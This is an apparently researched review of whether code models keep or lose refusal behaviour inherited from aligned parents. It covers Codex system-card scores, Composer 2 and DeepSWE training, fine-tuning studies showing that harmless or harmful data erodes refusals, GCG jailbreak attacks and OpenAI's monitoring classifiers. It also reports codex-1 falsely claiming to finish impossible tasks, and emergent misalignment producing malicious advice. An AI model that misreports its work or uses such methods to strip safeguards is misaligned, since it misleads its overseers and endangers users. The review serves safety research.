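| Qwen 0.5B | 8.3% | 15.8% | DeepSeek +7.5 points |

The 7B comparison is the fairest of these, since the models are almost the same size. Matching the models by coding score gives a similar result, with Qwen2.5-Coder 3B refusing 16.2 points more than its closest match, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B. Alibaba's models therefore seem to refuse more than DeepSeek's on this benchmark. The cause could be the tuning data, the pretraining text or the parent model, since Qwen2.5-Coder started from a general model and the DeepSeek model from random weights.

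The same problem affects claims about lost safety, as with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite and the much larger DeepSeek-V2 Chat.

### MergeAlign: safety from a sibling

A developer can also give a code model refusals without any further training. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024) introduces a method called MergeAlign, which needs three models: a base model, a specialist made from it and an aligned chat model made from the same base. For code, the researchers used Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They worked out how each of the two descendants' weights differed from the base model's, and added both differences to the base:

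merged = base + (code model − base) + (chat model − base)

Adding the first difference to the base gives the code model, so MergeAlign amounts to adding a chat vector to Qwen2.5-Coder, just as Huang and colleagues added one to a model trained on Chinese.

The merged model was safer than Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and the researchers call the effect on its coding ability, measured with basic Python problems, "minimal". But merging Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the same chat model produced a model that was worse at mathematics and less safe. The researchers suggest that mathematical reasoning may be especially sensitive to changes in the weights.

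The study's safety benchmarks consist of general harmful requests, so the gain may not extend to malware, particularly when the request looks like ordinary programming. The experiment also used the plain code model rather than Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, so it can't show whether merging works better than Alibaba's own instruction tuning.

Merging adds safety training that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B never had, rather than restoring something it lost during code training. In the formula, the safety training is in the difference between the chat model and the base, which Alibaba produced by tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a separate branch from the code model. The merged model has this aligned chat model as one of its parents and inherits safety training through that model's weights, unlike Qwen2.5-Coder itself.

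## Code models built on a chat model that already refused

A few code models started from a model that already had safety training. DeepSWE-Preview, an open coding agent from July 2025, was built on Qwen3-32B, a finished chat model from Alibaba that declines most harmful requests. OpenAI describes several of its recent Codex models as versions of general models that already refused such requests. Composer 2, from the code-editor company Cursor, probably also started from a model with safety training.

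Of these three developers, only OpenAI gives safety scores for both its code models and the general models they were built on. In the clearest comparison, which used cyberattack requests taken from real use, compliance with OpenAI's rules fell modestly, from 96.6% for GPT-5.2-Thinking to 92.1% for GPT-5.2-Codex.

| Code model | Starting model | Training for code | Safety data described | Scores for parent and child |
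|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-Preview | Qwen3-32B | 200 steps of reinforcement learning | None | None |
| Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5, probably the finished chat model | Continued pretraining, short instruction tuning, reinforcement learning | None | None |
| codex-1 | o3 | Reinforcement learning | Yes, including malware | General harmful requests only |
| GPT-5-Codex | GPT-5 | Reinforcement learning | Yes, including malware | General harmful requests only |
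| GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.2 | Not described in detail | Yes, including malware | Cyberattack requests |

### DeepSWE: reinforcement learning on a chat model

The *DeepSWE-Preview* model card, from the Berkeley research team Agentica, lists the model's parent as Qwen3-32B "with thinking mode enabled", meaning that it reasons at length before it answers. Qwen3-32B is a chat model, although in the earlier Qwen2.5 family Alibaba gave names without a suffix to base models. Tang and Yen's test of Qwen3-32B shows that it had refusal behavior that DeepSWE-Preview could inherit.

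Together AI worked on the model with Agentica, and its announcement, *DeepSWE* (2025), states that training began with Qwen3-32B and used only reinforcement learning. The title that Agentica asks people to cite can also mislead readers, because it describes a coding agent trained "from Scratch". That presumably means Agentica skipped the usual stage of training on supervised examples.

Agentica trained the model on 4,500 software problems. For each problem, the model could search a project's files, edit them and run commands before submitting a fix. It received a reward of 1 if the fix passed the chosen tests within five minutes and 0 otherwise. After 200 training steps, it solved 42% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software bugs, up from 23%.

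Agentica describes no safety data, so DeepSWE inherited its safety training through its parent's weights. Agentica also reports no refusal test, so it is unknown how much of that training survived.

The training method gives some idea of what to expect. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the others:

advantage of an attempt = its reward − average reward of the other attempts

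Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If three of eight attempts pass, each success has an advantage of 1 − 2/7 = 0.71, and each failure has 0 − 3/7 = −0.43. A refusal would earn no reward, so it would get the same −0.43 as a broken fix.

A model has almost no reason to refuse a request to fix an ordinary bug, so training would seldom have penalized refusals directly. If training did make the model refuse less, this was probably a side effect of changing weights that also affect refusal.

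Agentica also removed a common limit on such side effects, a penalty that grows as the model's outputs drift away from those of the model it was trained from. Agentica dropped the penalty so that staying close to the original would not limit the new model. Still, 200 steps on one kind of task is little training compared with the trillions of tokens used for some code models. Most of Qwen3-32B's refusals may well have survived, but confirming this would require testing both models, whose weights are public. A fair test would have to give both models the system prompt and tools that Agentica recommends for DeepSWE.

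### Composer 2: a chat model that Cursor calls a "base model"

Cursor was slow to name the models on which it built Composer, the series that powers the coding agent in its editor. The software developer Simon Willison noticed that Cursor did not disclose in its announcement of the first Composer model whether it had trained the model from scratch. When asked whether Composer was a fine-tune of an open model, a Cursor researcher replied that the company's main focus was reinforcement learning.

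The launch post for Composer 2, on March 19, 2026, didn't name a parent model either. The Chinese company Moonshot AI then confirmed that Composer 2 was built on its Kimi K2.5 model, in a statement that Willison (2026) quoted the next day. Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) repeatedly calls Kimi K2.5 the "base model", which seems to mean only the model Cursor started with. A base model in the strict sense only predicts text, and would have had no safety training for Composer 2 to inherit. The report compares Composer 2 with Kimi on programming tasks that require many steps. It lists a score of 36.0% for Kimi on CursorBench, a test made from the work of Cursor's own engineers, and repeats the scores that Kimi's makers had reported on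 two public benchmarks of this kind. A pure text predictor would normally do very badly on such tasks, so these scores almost certainly belong to the finished model.

That makes an aligned parent likely but doesn't prove it. Cursor could have tested the finished model and then trained an earlier checkpoint, which is more plausible because it had a commercial agreement covering Kimi. The report gives no refusal rate for Kimi K2.5, so it's unclear how much safety training that model had.

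If Cursor started from the finished Kimi K2.5 model, Composer 2 fits the popular account of code models better than Code Llama does, because its heavy code training came after the safety training. Cursor first continued pretraining Kimi K2.5 on a large, mostly code dataset. It then tuned the model briefly on selected coding tasks and finished with large-scale reinforcement learning in copies of its own editor environment. Huang and colleagues found that a Llama 2 chat model kept much of its safety after they trained it on Chinese text, but Composer 2 is much larger and was trained on code, so the same may not be true of it.

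The rewards in the last stage covered the quality of the solution, coding style, communication and effort, with penalties for habits such as making a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. Cursor lists no reward for declining a harmful request.

Unlike Agentica, Cursor did penalize drift. It used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are:

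KL(q ‖ p) = average of log(q(x) / p(x)) over outputs x drawn from q

In this kind of training, q is normally the model being trained and p is a fixed copy of it, often from the start of reinforcement learning. The penalty grows when the model gives high probability to outputs that are unlikely under the copy.

This gives refusals limited protection, because the average covers only outputs that the model produces during training, and those came from coding tasks. If the training set contained no requests for ransomware, the model could change how it answers them without increasing the penalty. If the fixed copy was made after continued pretraining, staying close to it can't restore anything that stage removed.

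In a smaller experiment, Cursor gave three copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B small, medium and large amounts of continued pretraining. Each copy then had the same kind of brief tuning and an identical reinforcement learning run. Cursor was testing whether better text prediction led to higher rewards, and found that it did. Sending malware requests to the original model and the three copies would show whether refusals fall as code training increases.

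DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor also built Composer 2.5 on Kimi, following the Composer 2 recipe, but did not disclose the added training data. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reports that Cursor is training its next model from scratch, so any refusals it has will have to come from its own training data.

### Two kinds of Codex

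OpenAI has used the name Codex for models built from very different models. The original Codex, from 2021, was GPT-3 with further training on code. GPT-3 was a base model, and OpenAI released Codex more than a year before ChatGPT, so the original Codex had no chat-style safety training to inherit.

OpenAI reused the name Codex in May 2025 for a coding agent that runs on a model called codex-1. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) describes codex-1 as a version of o3, a general reasoning model that already refused harmful requests. OpenAI trained codex-1 with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks.

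The addendum compares codex-1 with o3 on 13 categories of general harmful requests. The score is the share of answers that contain nothing OpenAI's policies forbid, so a harmless answer counts as much as a refusal. codex-1 scored lower in six categories and the same in seven. The average drop was 1.1 points, and the largest was 4 points on one type of request for personal data. Both models scored 100% on illicit activities. OpenAI later replaced these tests because its models were scoring too close to the maximum, so they may have been too easy to reveal a moderate loss.

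Codex-1 refused 97% of the malware tasks in a large machine-written set and 98% of those in a "golden set" written by OpenAI's policy experts. OpenAI gives no o3 score on either set. OpenAI had also created new safety data for codex-1, with a wide range of malware-related prompts, code and computer environments. The high refusal rates could therefore come from o3, the new data or both.

### GPT-5-Codex beside GPT-5

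OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) introduces GPT-5-Codex as a version of GPT-5 "optimized for agentic coding". The malware test again leaves out the general model:

| Type of request | GPT-5 (thinking) | GPT-5-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Malware, golden set | Not given | 100% |
| Illicit, nonviolent | 79.0% | 85.8% |
| Illicit, violent | 91.2% | 93.5% |

The malware figure is a refusal rate. The other two rows come from a newer, harder set of conversations that resemble real use. They are the closest available comparison, but they cover illegal activities in general and may include little or no malware.

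OpenAI prints the 100% malware score next to codex-1's 98%, but the two-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of training GPT-5 for code, because codex-1 is a version of o3. The addendum also doesn't give the number of cases in the golden set. With 50 cases, the two scores would differ by a single answer.

GPT-5-Codex scored higher than GPT-5 in seven of the 11 categories of general requests and lower in the other four. OpenAI attributes the lower scores to natural noise in the test. Noise could also explain some of the higher scores, so the results suggest that code training made little overall difference, not that it made the model safer. They also can't rule out that code training made the model less safe on malware requests and that the new safety data then corrected this.

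### GPT-5.2-Codex: a measured fall

OpenAI's next major Codex model is harder to compare with a parent model because the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* describes its starting point only as "an update to our foundational reasoning model".

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (December 2025) provides a much better comparison. It tests GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.2-Thinking, the reasoning version of the general model, on the same cybersecurity requests. OpenAI had trained both models to help with legitimate security questions and to refuse or de-escalate requests for operational help with attacks, including malware creation. The score is the share of answers that follow this policy, measured on data not used in training.

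| Test data | GPT-5.1-Thinking | GPT-5.2-Thinking | GPT-5.2-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| From real use | 86.6% | 96.6% | 92.1% |
| Synthetic | 93.0% | 99.3% | 93.9% |

Putting compliance rates in place of refusal rates in the formula for safety erosion gives:

E (real use) = 96.6 − 92.1 = 4.5 points

E (synthetic) = 99.3 − 93.9 = 5.4 points

OpenAI describes GPT-5.2-Codex as "slightly below" the general model, which is fair for the scores, but the difference looks larger in terms of failures. The share of answers that broke the policy rose from 3.4% to 7.9% on data from real use and from 0.7% to 6.1% on synthetic data. GPT-5.2-Codex still did better on both sets than the older general model, GPT-5.1-Thinking.

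OpenAI also reports a minimal fall in helpfulness on harmless cybersecurity requests and a small fall on risky requests that have legitimate uses, so the lower compliance score doesn't seem to result from the model being more helpful.

OpenAI doesn't specify which checkpoint "a version of GPT-5.2" refers to, so it is unclear whether the gap counts as erosion. If OpenAI trained the finished GPT-5.2-Thinking for code, it does. If both models came from an earlier GPT-5.2 checkpoint and then had separate safety training, like Llama 2 Chat and Code Llama - Instruct, it doesn't, because neither model was built on the other.

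The same two models differ far more on a biology test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2-Thinking refused 30% of questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge or answered them only in a limited, safe form, compared with 0.1% for GPT-5.2-Codex. These questions come from a knowledge test, and many of the refusals may have been unnecessary. The result still shows that a Codex model can lack a cautious behavior that is common in its general counterpart. The biology gap is an exception, since every model refused or limited fewer than 4% of its answers on each of the card's other capability tests.

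### GPT-5.3-Codex and its monitors

GPT-5.3-Codex, from February 2026, is the newest Codex model with its own system card. OpenAI describes it as combining the coding performance of GPT-5.2-Codex with the reasoning and knowledge of GPT-5.2, but this description doesn't identify a single parent model. On cybersecurity requests, it followed OpenAI's policy more often than GPT-5.2-Codex and slightly less often than GPT-5.2-Thinking. OpenAI reports that the model had become more helpful with legitimate security work, so part of the gap with GPT-5.2-Thinking may be deliberate.

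OpenAI also added a monitoring system around GPT-5.3-Codex. A classifier first picks out conversations about cybersecurity. A second model then checks whether a response is safe to show the user, and OpenAI redirects some high-risk traffic to less capable models. Someone who sends malware requests to the product could therefore see a block from the monitor or an answer from a different model, and neither would show whether GPT-5.3-Codex itself had inherited refusals.

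When Cursor compared Composer 2 with other models on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, OpenAI's filters blocked three tasks given to GPT-5.3-Codex and five given to GPT-5.4. Cursor scored each blocked task as a failure.

### How added safety training hides a loss

DeepSWE and the Codex models differ in a way that matters for any claim about inheritance. Agentica describes only code training, so a change in DeepSWE's refusals would have one main cause. OpenAI trained its models for code and also trained them to refuse. The measured change is then the net result of two effects:

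E = loss from code training − gain from added safety training

Suppose a general model refuses 90% of malware requests. Code training lowers this to 75%, and new safety data raises it to 95%. Then E is −5, and the code model looks safer than its parent even though code training removed 15 points. The final score would be the same if code training had done no damage and the safety data had added 5 points.

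Code training could therefore have lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's compliance by more than the 4.5 points observed. This would be true if GPT-5.2-Thinking was the parent and the added safety training recovered any of the loss.

OpenAI writes that its existing policies and training data for ChatGPT lead to refusals of related coding tasks, such as building a website to sell illegal drugs. Codex-1 could have inherited those refusals through o3's weights, or OpenAI could have trained it on the same data again. In either case, OpenAI made the new dataset because it thought the existing refusals needed strengthening for malware.

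Separating the effects of code training from those of the added safety training would require testing the general model, the model after code training alone, and the finished code model on the same malware requests. If OpenAI mixed the two kinds of training, a checkpoint with only code training may not exist, and OpenAI would have to train a second model without the added safety data.

OpenAI did publish before-and-after scores for another behavior. Early versions of codex-1 often claimed to have finished impossible tasks, such as editing code that didn't exist. OpenAI trained the model to admit when it couldn't complete a task, and the share of correct admissions rose from 15% to 85%. Similar scores for malware, along with o3's score, would show how much of codex-1's 98% was new rather than inherited from o3.

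### The end of the separate Codex line

OpenAI stopped making separate coding models after GPT-5.3-Codex. *Introducing GPT-5.4* states that the new general model incorporates GPT-5.3-Codex's coding capabilities. In April 2026, OpenAI's Romain Huet confirmed that GPT-5.5 would have no Codex version either (quoted in Willison, 2026). General models now also inherit from code models, as happened when DeepSeek merged its chat and code models into V2.5. OpenAI doesn't explain whether GPT-5.4 acquired the coding capabilities through GPT-5.3-Codex's weights, training data or both.

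## Experiments that fine-tune an aligned chat model on code

Developers rarely publish refusal scores for both a code model and its parent. Researchers can instead fine-tune a chat model that already refuses harmful requests and test it before and after. These experiments show that harmless training data can weaken refusals. But the study that made this widely known used no code, and there is little evidence on ordinary code. In the experiment closest to this, five chat models trained to act as coding agents all had lower refusal rates afterwards, by 3 to 17 percentage points.

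### The 2023 study behind the claim

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two aligned models, Llama 2 7B Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, on Alpaca and Dolly, which are general collections of instructions and answers. They also trained the Llama model on LLaVA-Instruct, which teaches a model to answer questions about images. They trained each model for one pass through the data and used the officially recommended settings for Llama.

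The test had 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta's or OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that got a 5.

| Training data | Llama 2 7B Chat, before | After | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% | 4.5% | 23.9% |
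| LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% | Not tested | Not tested |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. The researchers kept each prompt, the requests and the judge the same before and after training, so the parent and child models can be compared directly. The comparison measures harmful answers, not refusals.

Harmless data did much less damage than harmful data. Fine-tuning on just ten explicitly harmful examples raised the harmfulness rate to 50.0% for Llama and 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened safety more. Mixing 500 safety examples into the Alpaca dataset cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the original 5.5%.

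Malware was one of four categories in which safety weakened more than in the others in every run on harmless data. None of the three datasets is a code dataset, so this isn't direct evidence about code models. General instruction data trains a model to answer many kinds of questions in prose, and many harmful requests also call for an answer in prose. Programming exercises differ from most harmful requests, so training on them might do less damage overall, but they resemble requests for malware, so it might do more damage in that category. Qi and colleagues' results on general data can't settle this.

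### Ordinary code

The obvious experiment would be to fine-tune a finished chat model only on one well-known set of programming exercises and measure its refusals of malware requests before and after. Such sets include Code Alpaca, those made with Evol-Instruct (the method behind WizardCoder) and those made with OSS-Instruct (the method behind Magicoder). Few published studies come close to this experiment, though the merging experiments by Farn and colleagues did include code generation.

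The closest match that reports refusals for code tasks is *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* by Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned each of five aligned models on CodeActInstruct, a set of harmless demonstrations in which an agent solves tasks by writing and running Python. They used ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with one pass through the data for the open models.

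They tested the models on RedCode-Exec, a set of about 2,000 risky tasks in a sandbox. Typical tasks are deleting the file that stores a system's user accounts and sending a system file to another address.

| Parent | Refused before | Refused after | Fall in points | Carried out before | Carried out after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 15.17% | 2.60% | 12.57 | 43.38% | 66.06% |
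| GLM-4 9B Chat | 13.70% | 1.48% | 12.22 | 63.29% | 72.39% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 6.02% | 3.10% | 2.92 | 58.33% | 86.02% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.05% | 37.01% | 3.04 | 30.09% | 41.96% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19.86% | 3.15% | 16.71 | 50.23% | 77.82% |

All five models refused less often after training, and Llama, GLM and Gemini lost more than 80% of their refusals. This is safety erosion in the strict sense, because each model was known to be aligned before fine-tuning.

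But the parent models refused little to begin with, partly because they were prompted to run code for the user whenever possible, and partly because many of the tasks have innocent uses. Administrators also delete and copy system files, for example. RedCode-Exec tests whether an agent will run dangerous code on the machine it is using, and a model that has become more willing to do this may still refuse to write ransomware.

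The rise in harmful tasks completed overstates the loss of caution. Qwen's completion rate rose by 27.7 points after fine-tuning, but its refusal rate fell by only 2.9. The share of tasks it neither refused nor completed fell from about 36% to 11%, so about 25 points of the rise came from Qwen getting better at tasks it used to attempt and fail. Skill inflated Code Llama's CyberSecEval scores in the same way.

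OpenAI's fine-tuning service may also explain why GPT-4o-mini lost little safety. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tuned the model through that service on Alpaca and Dolly, and it became less harmful. They concluded that OpenAI had probably built in its own safety measures. If so, the GPT-4o-mini result is weak evidence of what the training data alone would do.

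A second experiment used training data closer to ordinary programming exercises and found a large loss of safety, but from a weaker parent model. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) started with the Llama 2 7B base model and gave it their own safety training, using 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that sounded harmful. They then trained the result for three passes on 10,000 Python problems with explained solutions. They used LoRA, which saves computing resources by training a small set of added weights instead of the original ones.

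After the Python training, the model gave unsafe answers to 46.4% of harmful requests, averaged over three general test sets and judged by Meta's Llama Guard 3. The tables don't give the rate before training, but it was probably low, because a version trained to keep its internal activity close to the safety-tuned model's ended at 4.3%.

The rate of unsafe answers depended heavily on the task. It was 66.0% after training on 5,000 math word problems and 6.2% after training to label 5,000 film-review sentences as positive or negative. Training on code produced a rate between the two, even with twice as many examples.

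This parent model had only one round of supervised safety training, while Llama 2 Chat also had several rounds of reinforcement learning. Its refusals may have been easier to remove, so the 46.4% isn't a good estimate for Llama 2 Chat. The harmful requests were also general ones.

Alssum and colleagues prevented the loss of safety by mixing 500 of the original safety examples into the Python training and training the model to match its earlier outputs on them. Unsafe answers fell to 0.5%, and the share of HumanEval problems solved dropped from 20.7% to 18.9%. A developer who includes some safety data when training an aligned model on code may therefore preserve its safety with little loss of coding ability.

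### Security material and deliberately insecure code

Arguments about code models also often bring up training on security material or on code with deliberate security holes. CyberLLMInstruct, a 2025 dataset of cybersecurity instructions and answers, was built to study how training on security material affects safety. Results from either kind of data can't be applied to ordinary programming exercises.

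Security material includes topics such as malware and phishing, so an aligned model may well refuse some of the requests in it. Training on the answers then directly teaches the model to comply with requests it used to decline, which a Python exercise about sorting a list does not do.

When Alssum and colleagues replaced 10% of their Python data with harmful requests and harmful answers, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 46.4% to 86.9%. Their harmful examples were more extreme than most security training material, but the increase is still a reason not to count a dataset that mixes code with attack instructions as ordinary code.

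*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) describes and reanalyzes a well-known experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned aligned models on programming requests answered with code that contained security holes. The users in the data hadn't asked for insecure code. After fine-tuning, the models behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming, for example by giving malicious advice. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

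The experiment had two controls. In one, the models trained on secure code. In the other, they trained on the same insecure answers, but the user explained that the code was for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. Neither produced the broad misbehavior.

So the insecure-code result is weak evidence that code training makes models unsafe. If anything, the secure-code control is evidence against this, because those models also trained only on code. But the researchers were looking for bad behavior in open-ended conversation, not testing refusals, and a model that behaves well in conversation could still have become more willing to write a keylogger.

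The control with a stated purpose suggests that the models learned from more than the code itself. Giordani compared the changes that training on each version would make to the weights of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The answers were identical, but the two versions pushed the weights in different and sometimes opposite directions. Training a model to give someone a flawed program without telling them seems to teach it something about how to treat people, which ordinary exercises with correct solutions do not.

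Giordani also argues that the misbehavior is mostly a return to the base model's behavior. The base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and the version trained on insecure code gave similarly high probabilities to a sample harmful answer, while the instruct version gave it a much lower one. Giordani presents this as support for the interpretation but doesn't claim to have proved it. If it is correct, training on insecure code weakened the safety behavior that instruction tuning had added to the code model. That wouldn't show that Alibaba lost any safety training when it first made the code model, since Alibaba had started from a base model.

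### Training a model to answer what it would refuse

Qi and colleagues suggested two reasons why fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. The model may forget its safety training as it learns something new, or training for helpfulness may conflict with training for harmlessness. More recent work gives a narrower explanation that is easier to test on code.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) propose in *Safety Offset Learning* that the damage comes from harmless requests that the model is inclined to refuse. When the training data pairs a request that only sounds dangerous with a helpful answer, training pushes the model from refusing toward answering. If the model learns this as a general habit, it will also start answering harmful requests.

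To test this, they took 100 ordinary request-and-answer pairs from a cleaned version of Alpaca. They rewrote each request in four ways that made Llama 3.1 8B Instruct progressively more likely to refuse, and kept the original harmless answers. This gave four datasets that differed only in their requests. They trained a copy of the model on each dataset, then tested it with 520 harmful requests and rated the harmfulness of its responses on a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help).

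| Training requests | Refused by the model before training | Harmfulness after training |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten, level 1 | 6% | 1.07 |
| Rewritten, level 2 | 18% | 1.62 |
| Rewritten, level 3 | 49% | 1.72 |
| Rewritten, level 4 | 88% | 2.03 |

The model scored 1.01 before any training and 1.00 after training on the unrewritten requests, so that training did no measurable harm. The harm grew with the share of requests that the model would have refused. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small increase from 1.62 to 1.72 is weak evidence, but the difference between the first and last levels is much more convincing.

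Training on harmless requests that the model initially refused did not always make it comply with harmful ones. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues inserted four alarming keywords into harmless requests. When they put the keywords together at the end, the model initially refused 94% of the requests, but after training on harmless answers to them, it complied with only 5% of harmful requests. When they scattered the same keywords through each request, the model initially refused 91%, but after training it complied with 69% of harmful requests. When the keywords were at the end, the model could apparently learn to ignore that part of the request. Scattered keywords offered no such shortcut, so it learned to refuse less in general.

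This suggests that ordinary programming exercises should do little damage, because a chat model has no reason to refuse most of them, and that security material should do much more. A few suspicious-sounding exercises, such as one about killing a process, probably wouldn't matter much, since in a set of 1,000 examples most of the harm appeared only once more than 70% of the requests were rewritten.

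The Python result from Alssum and colleagues is hard to reconcile with this prediction, because their model presumably refused few Python problems yet lost much of its safety. The amount of training may explain part of the difference. Three passes through 10,000 examples in batches of five make 6,000 weight updates, compared with 250 in the experiment with the four datasets. The weaker parent model may also have contributed. Qi and colleagues likewise found clear damage from ordinary Alpaca data, more than the theory would suggest, but they trained all of an older model's weights on far more of the data. Training a model to answer prompts it used to refuse is therefore probably one of several causes of lost safety.

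Another finding from Fraser and colleagues fits both the old explanation and the new one. They trained a small Llama model on its own answers to the questions in Alpaca and Dolly. This left it much less harmful than training on the original answers did, but slightly more harmful than before training. A model's own answers contain little that is new to it. They also include refusals of the questions it would decline, which preserves that behavior.

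For code models, this means the source of the answers could matter as much as their subject. Solutions written by a different model, as in most sets of programming exercises, require a bigger change than solutions the model being trained would have written itself.

### Tracing the damage to particular examples

Other work looks for the training examples that make a model less safe. An example's *gradient* gives the direction and size of the change that training on it would make to each of the model's weights. Examples with similar gradients change the model in similar ways, even if they look nothing alike. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) uses this to find harmless-looking data that pushes a model toward unsafe answers.

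They computed compressed gradients for all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a popular instruction-tuning dataset, and for 43,469 unsafe answers from a separate collection. Then they removed the 20% of Tulu 3 whose gradients were most similar to those of the unsafe answers, and trained several models on the rest. They attacked each model with GCG, a method that searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a harmful request.

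| Model | Attack success, all data | Random 20% removed | Most suspect 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 41.3% |

Removing the suspect examples helped in all three models, while removing random ones didn't, so the harm seems to be concentrated in part of the data. Reddy and colleagues describe a similar result from an earlier study by He and colleagues. Tuning on 100 harmless examples chosen by gradient raised attack success above 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random ones.

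Tulu 3 contains Code Alpaca, so the method also provides some evidence about ordinary programming exercises. It removed 17.3% of Code Alpaca, slightly less than the 20% it removed overall. Within Code Alpaca, it was more likely to remove general discussions of software architecture than answers with runnable code.

Reddy and colleagues also report that simple coding tasks stood out in another part of the dataset, PersonaHub. Requests to "write a Python function" were removed 1.74 times as often as that collection's average and might therefore look dangerous. But the average there was only 9.2%, so the removal rate for these requests was:

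1.74 × 9.2% = 16.0%

This is still below the 20% for the whole dataset. Simple Python tasks look suspect only when compared with the rest of PersonaHub, which includes many math problems that the method mostly kept.

Failed code was a stronger candidate. In a collection of math problems solved with Python, examples containing an error message were removed 1.71 times as often as average. Reddy and colleagues call all these patterns suggestive and don't claim that the features cause the harm. They didn't test this directly by removing only the code examples and retraining.

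The method probably responds to an example's subject as well as its effect. It removed about 40% of two collections of safety-related conversations, including some plain refusals. Removing too much data also undid the benefit. Attack success for Llama 3.2 1B was back to 39.0% when 40% of the data was removed.

Reddy and colleagues compare models trained on different versions of the data. They don't report scores from before the training or specify whether the models began as base or chat versions, so their results show which data leaves a model safer but not whether the model lost any safety it already had.

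The same technique is less useful for spotting insecure code before a model trains on it. After a Mistral model had trained on insecure code, its gradients could be used to distinguish that code from matching secure code fairly well. When one example of each was picked at random, the insecure one looked more like the model's harmful answers 86.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Before the training, the figure was 43.1%, no better than guessing. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, it was 55.2% before training and 60.4% after.

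### How much identical training runs differ

Most of these experiments report one training run per model, so small changes are hard to interpret. To measure how much results vary by chance, Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on Alpaca and Dolly. They repeated each run five times, changing only the random seed, which determines chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. They then tested the models on the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench.

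In the most extreme case, two runs with the same data and settings complied with 73% and 82% of the requests, so a result based on only one of them could have been off by 9 points by chance. Scores also changed when the researchers tested the same model repeatedly, because the models' outputs are partly random. One model responded to a hateful request by scolding the user on one attempt and complying on another. Fine-tuned models generally varied more than their parent models, so the "after" score in a before-and-after comparison is usually less certain.

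Despite the variation, every combination of model and dataset became more harmful on average. But this study also leaves unclear which versions of the models it started from. The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, while its footnotes link to the base versions. If the researchers used the base versions, fine-tuning removed refusals that the models had picked up in pretraining, not from a developer's safety training.

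A variation of 9 points is large compared with many of the differences people cite. In the coding-agent experiment, the drops of about 3 points for Qwen and GPT-4o-mini could easily be chance, but the drops of 12 to 17 points for the other three models are harder to explain that way. The comparison is rough because Hahm and colleagues used more test items and removed the randomness in word choice, though their results still depend on the training seed. The 4.5-point gap between GPT-5.2-Thinking and GPT-5.2-Codex would also be more convincing with repeated runs, although OpenAI's models and tests are very different from these.

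Repeating a run doesn't help if the test is a poor choice. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that conclusions about fine-tuning can change with the benchmark and the judge. For example, training Qwen2.5 7B Instruct as a coding agent changed its refusal rate by 3 points and the rate at which it carried out harmful tasks by 28 points.

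## Testing a claim that a code model lost its safety training

To show that a code model lost its safety training, a researcher has to identify the exact checkpoint its developer started from, then show that this parent refused harmful requests and that the code model refuses fewer of the same requests. Hahm and colleagues met all three requirements in their coding-agent experiment, because they chose the parent models, fine-tuned them, and ran the same test before and after. Comparing Code Llama with Llama 2 Chat doesn't meet the first requirement, because Llama 2 Chat isn't Code Llama's parent.

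The tester should run the same test on both models with the same system prompt. The tester should also read a sample of the answers, because judges probably counted much of StarCoder's nonsense as refusals. A single comparison can't establish a small loss, since identical training runs can produce models whose scores differ by several points.

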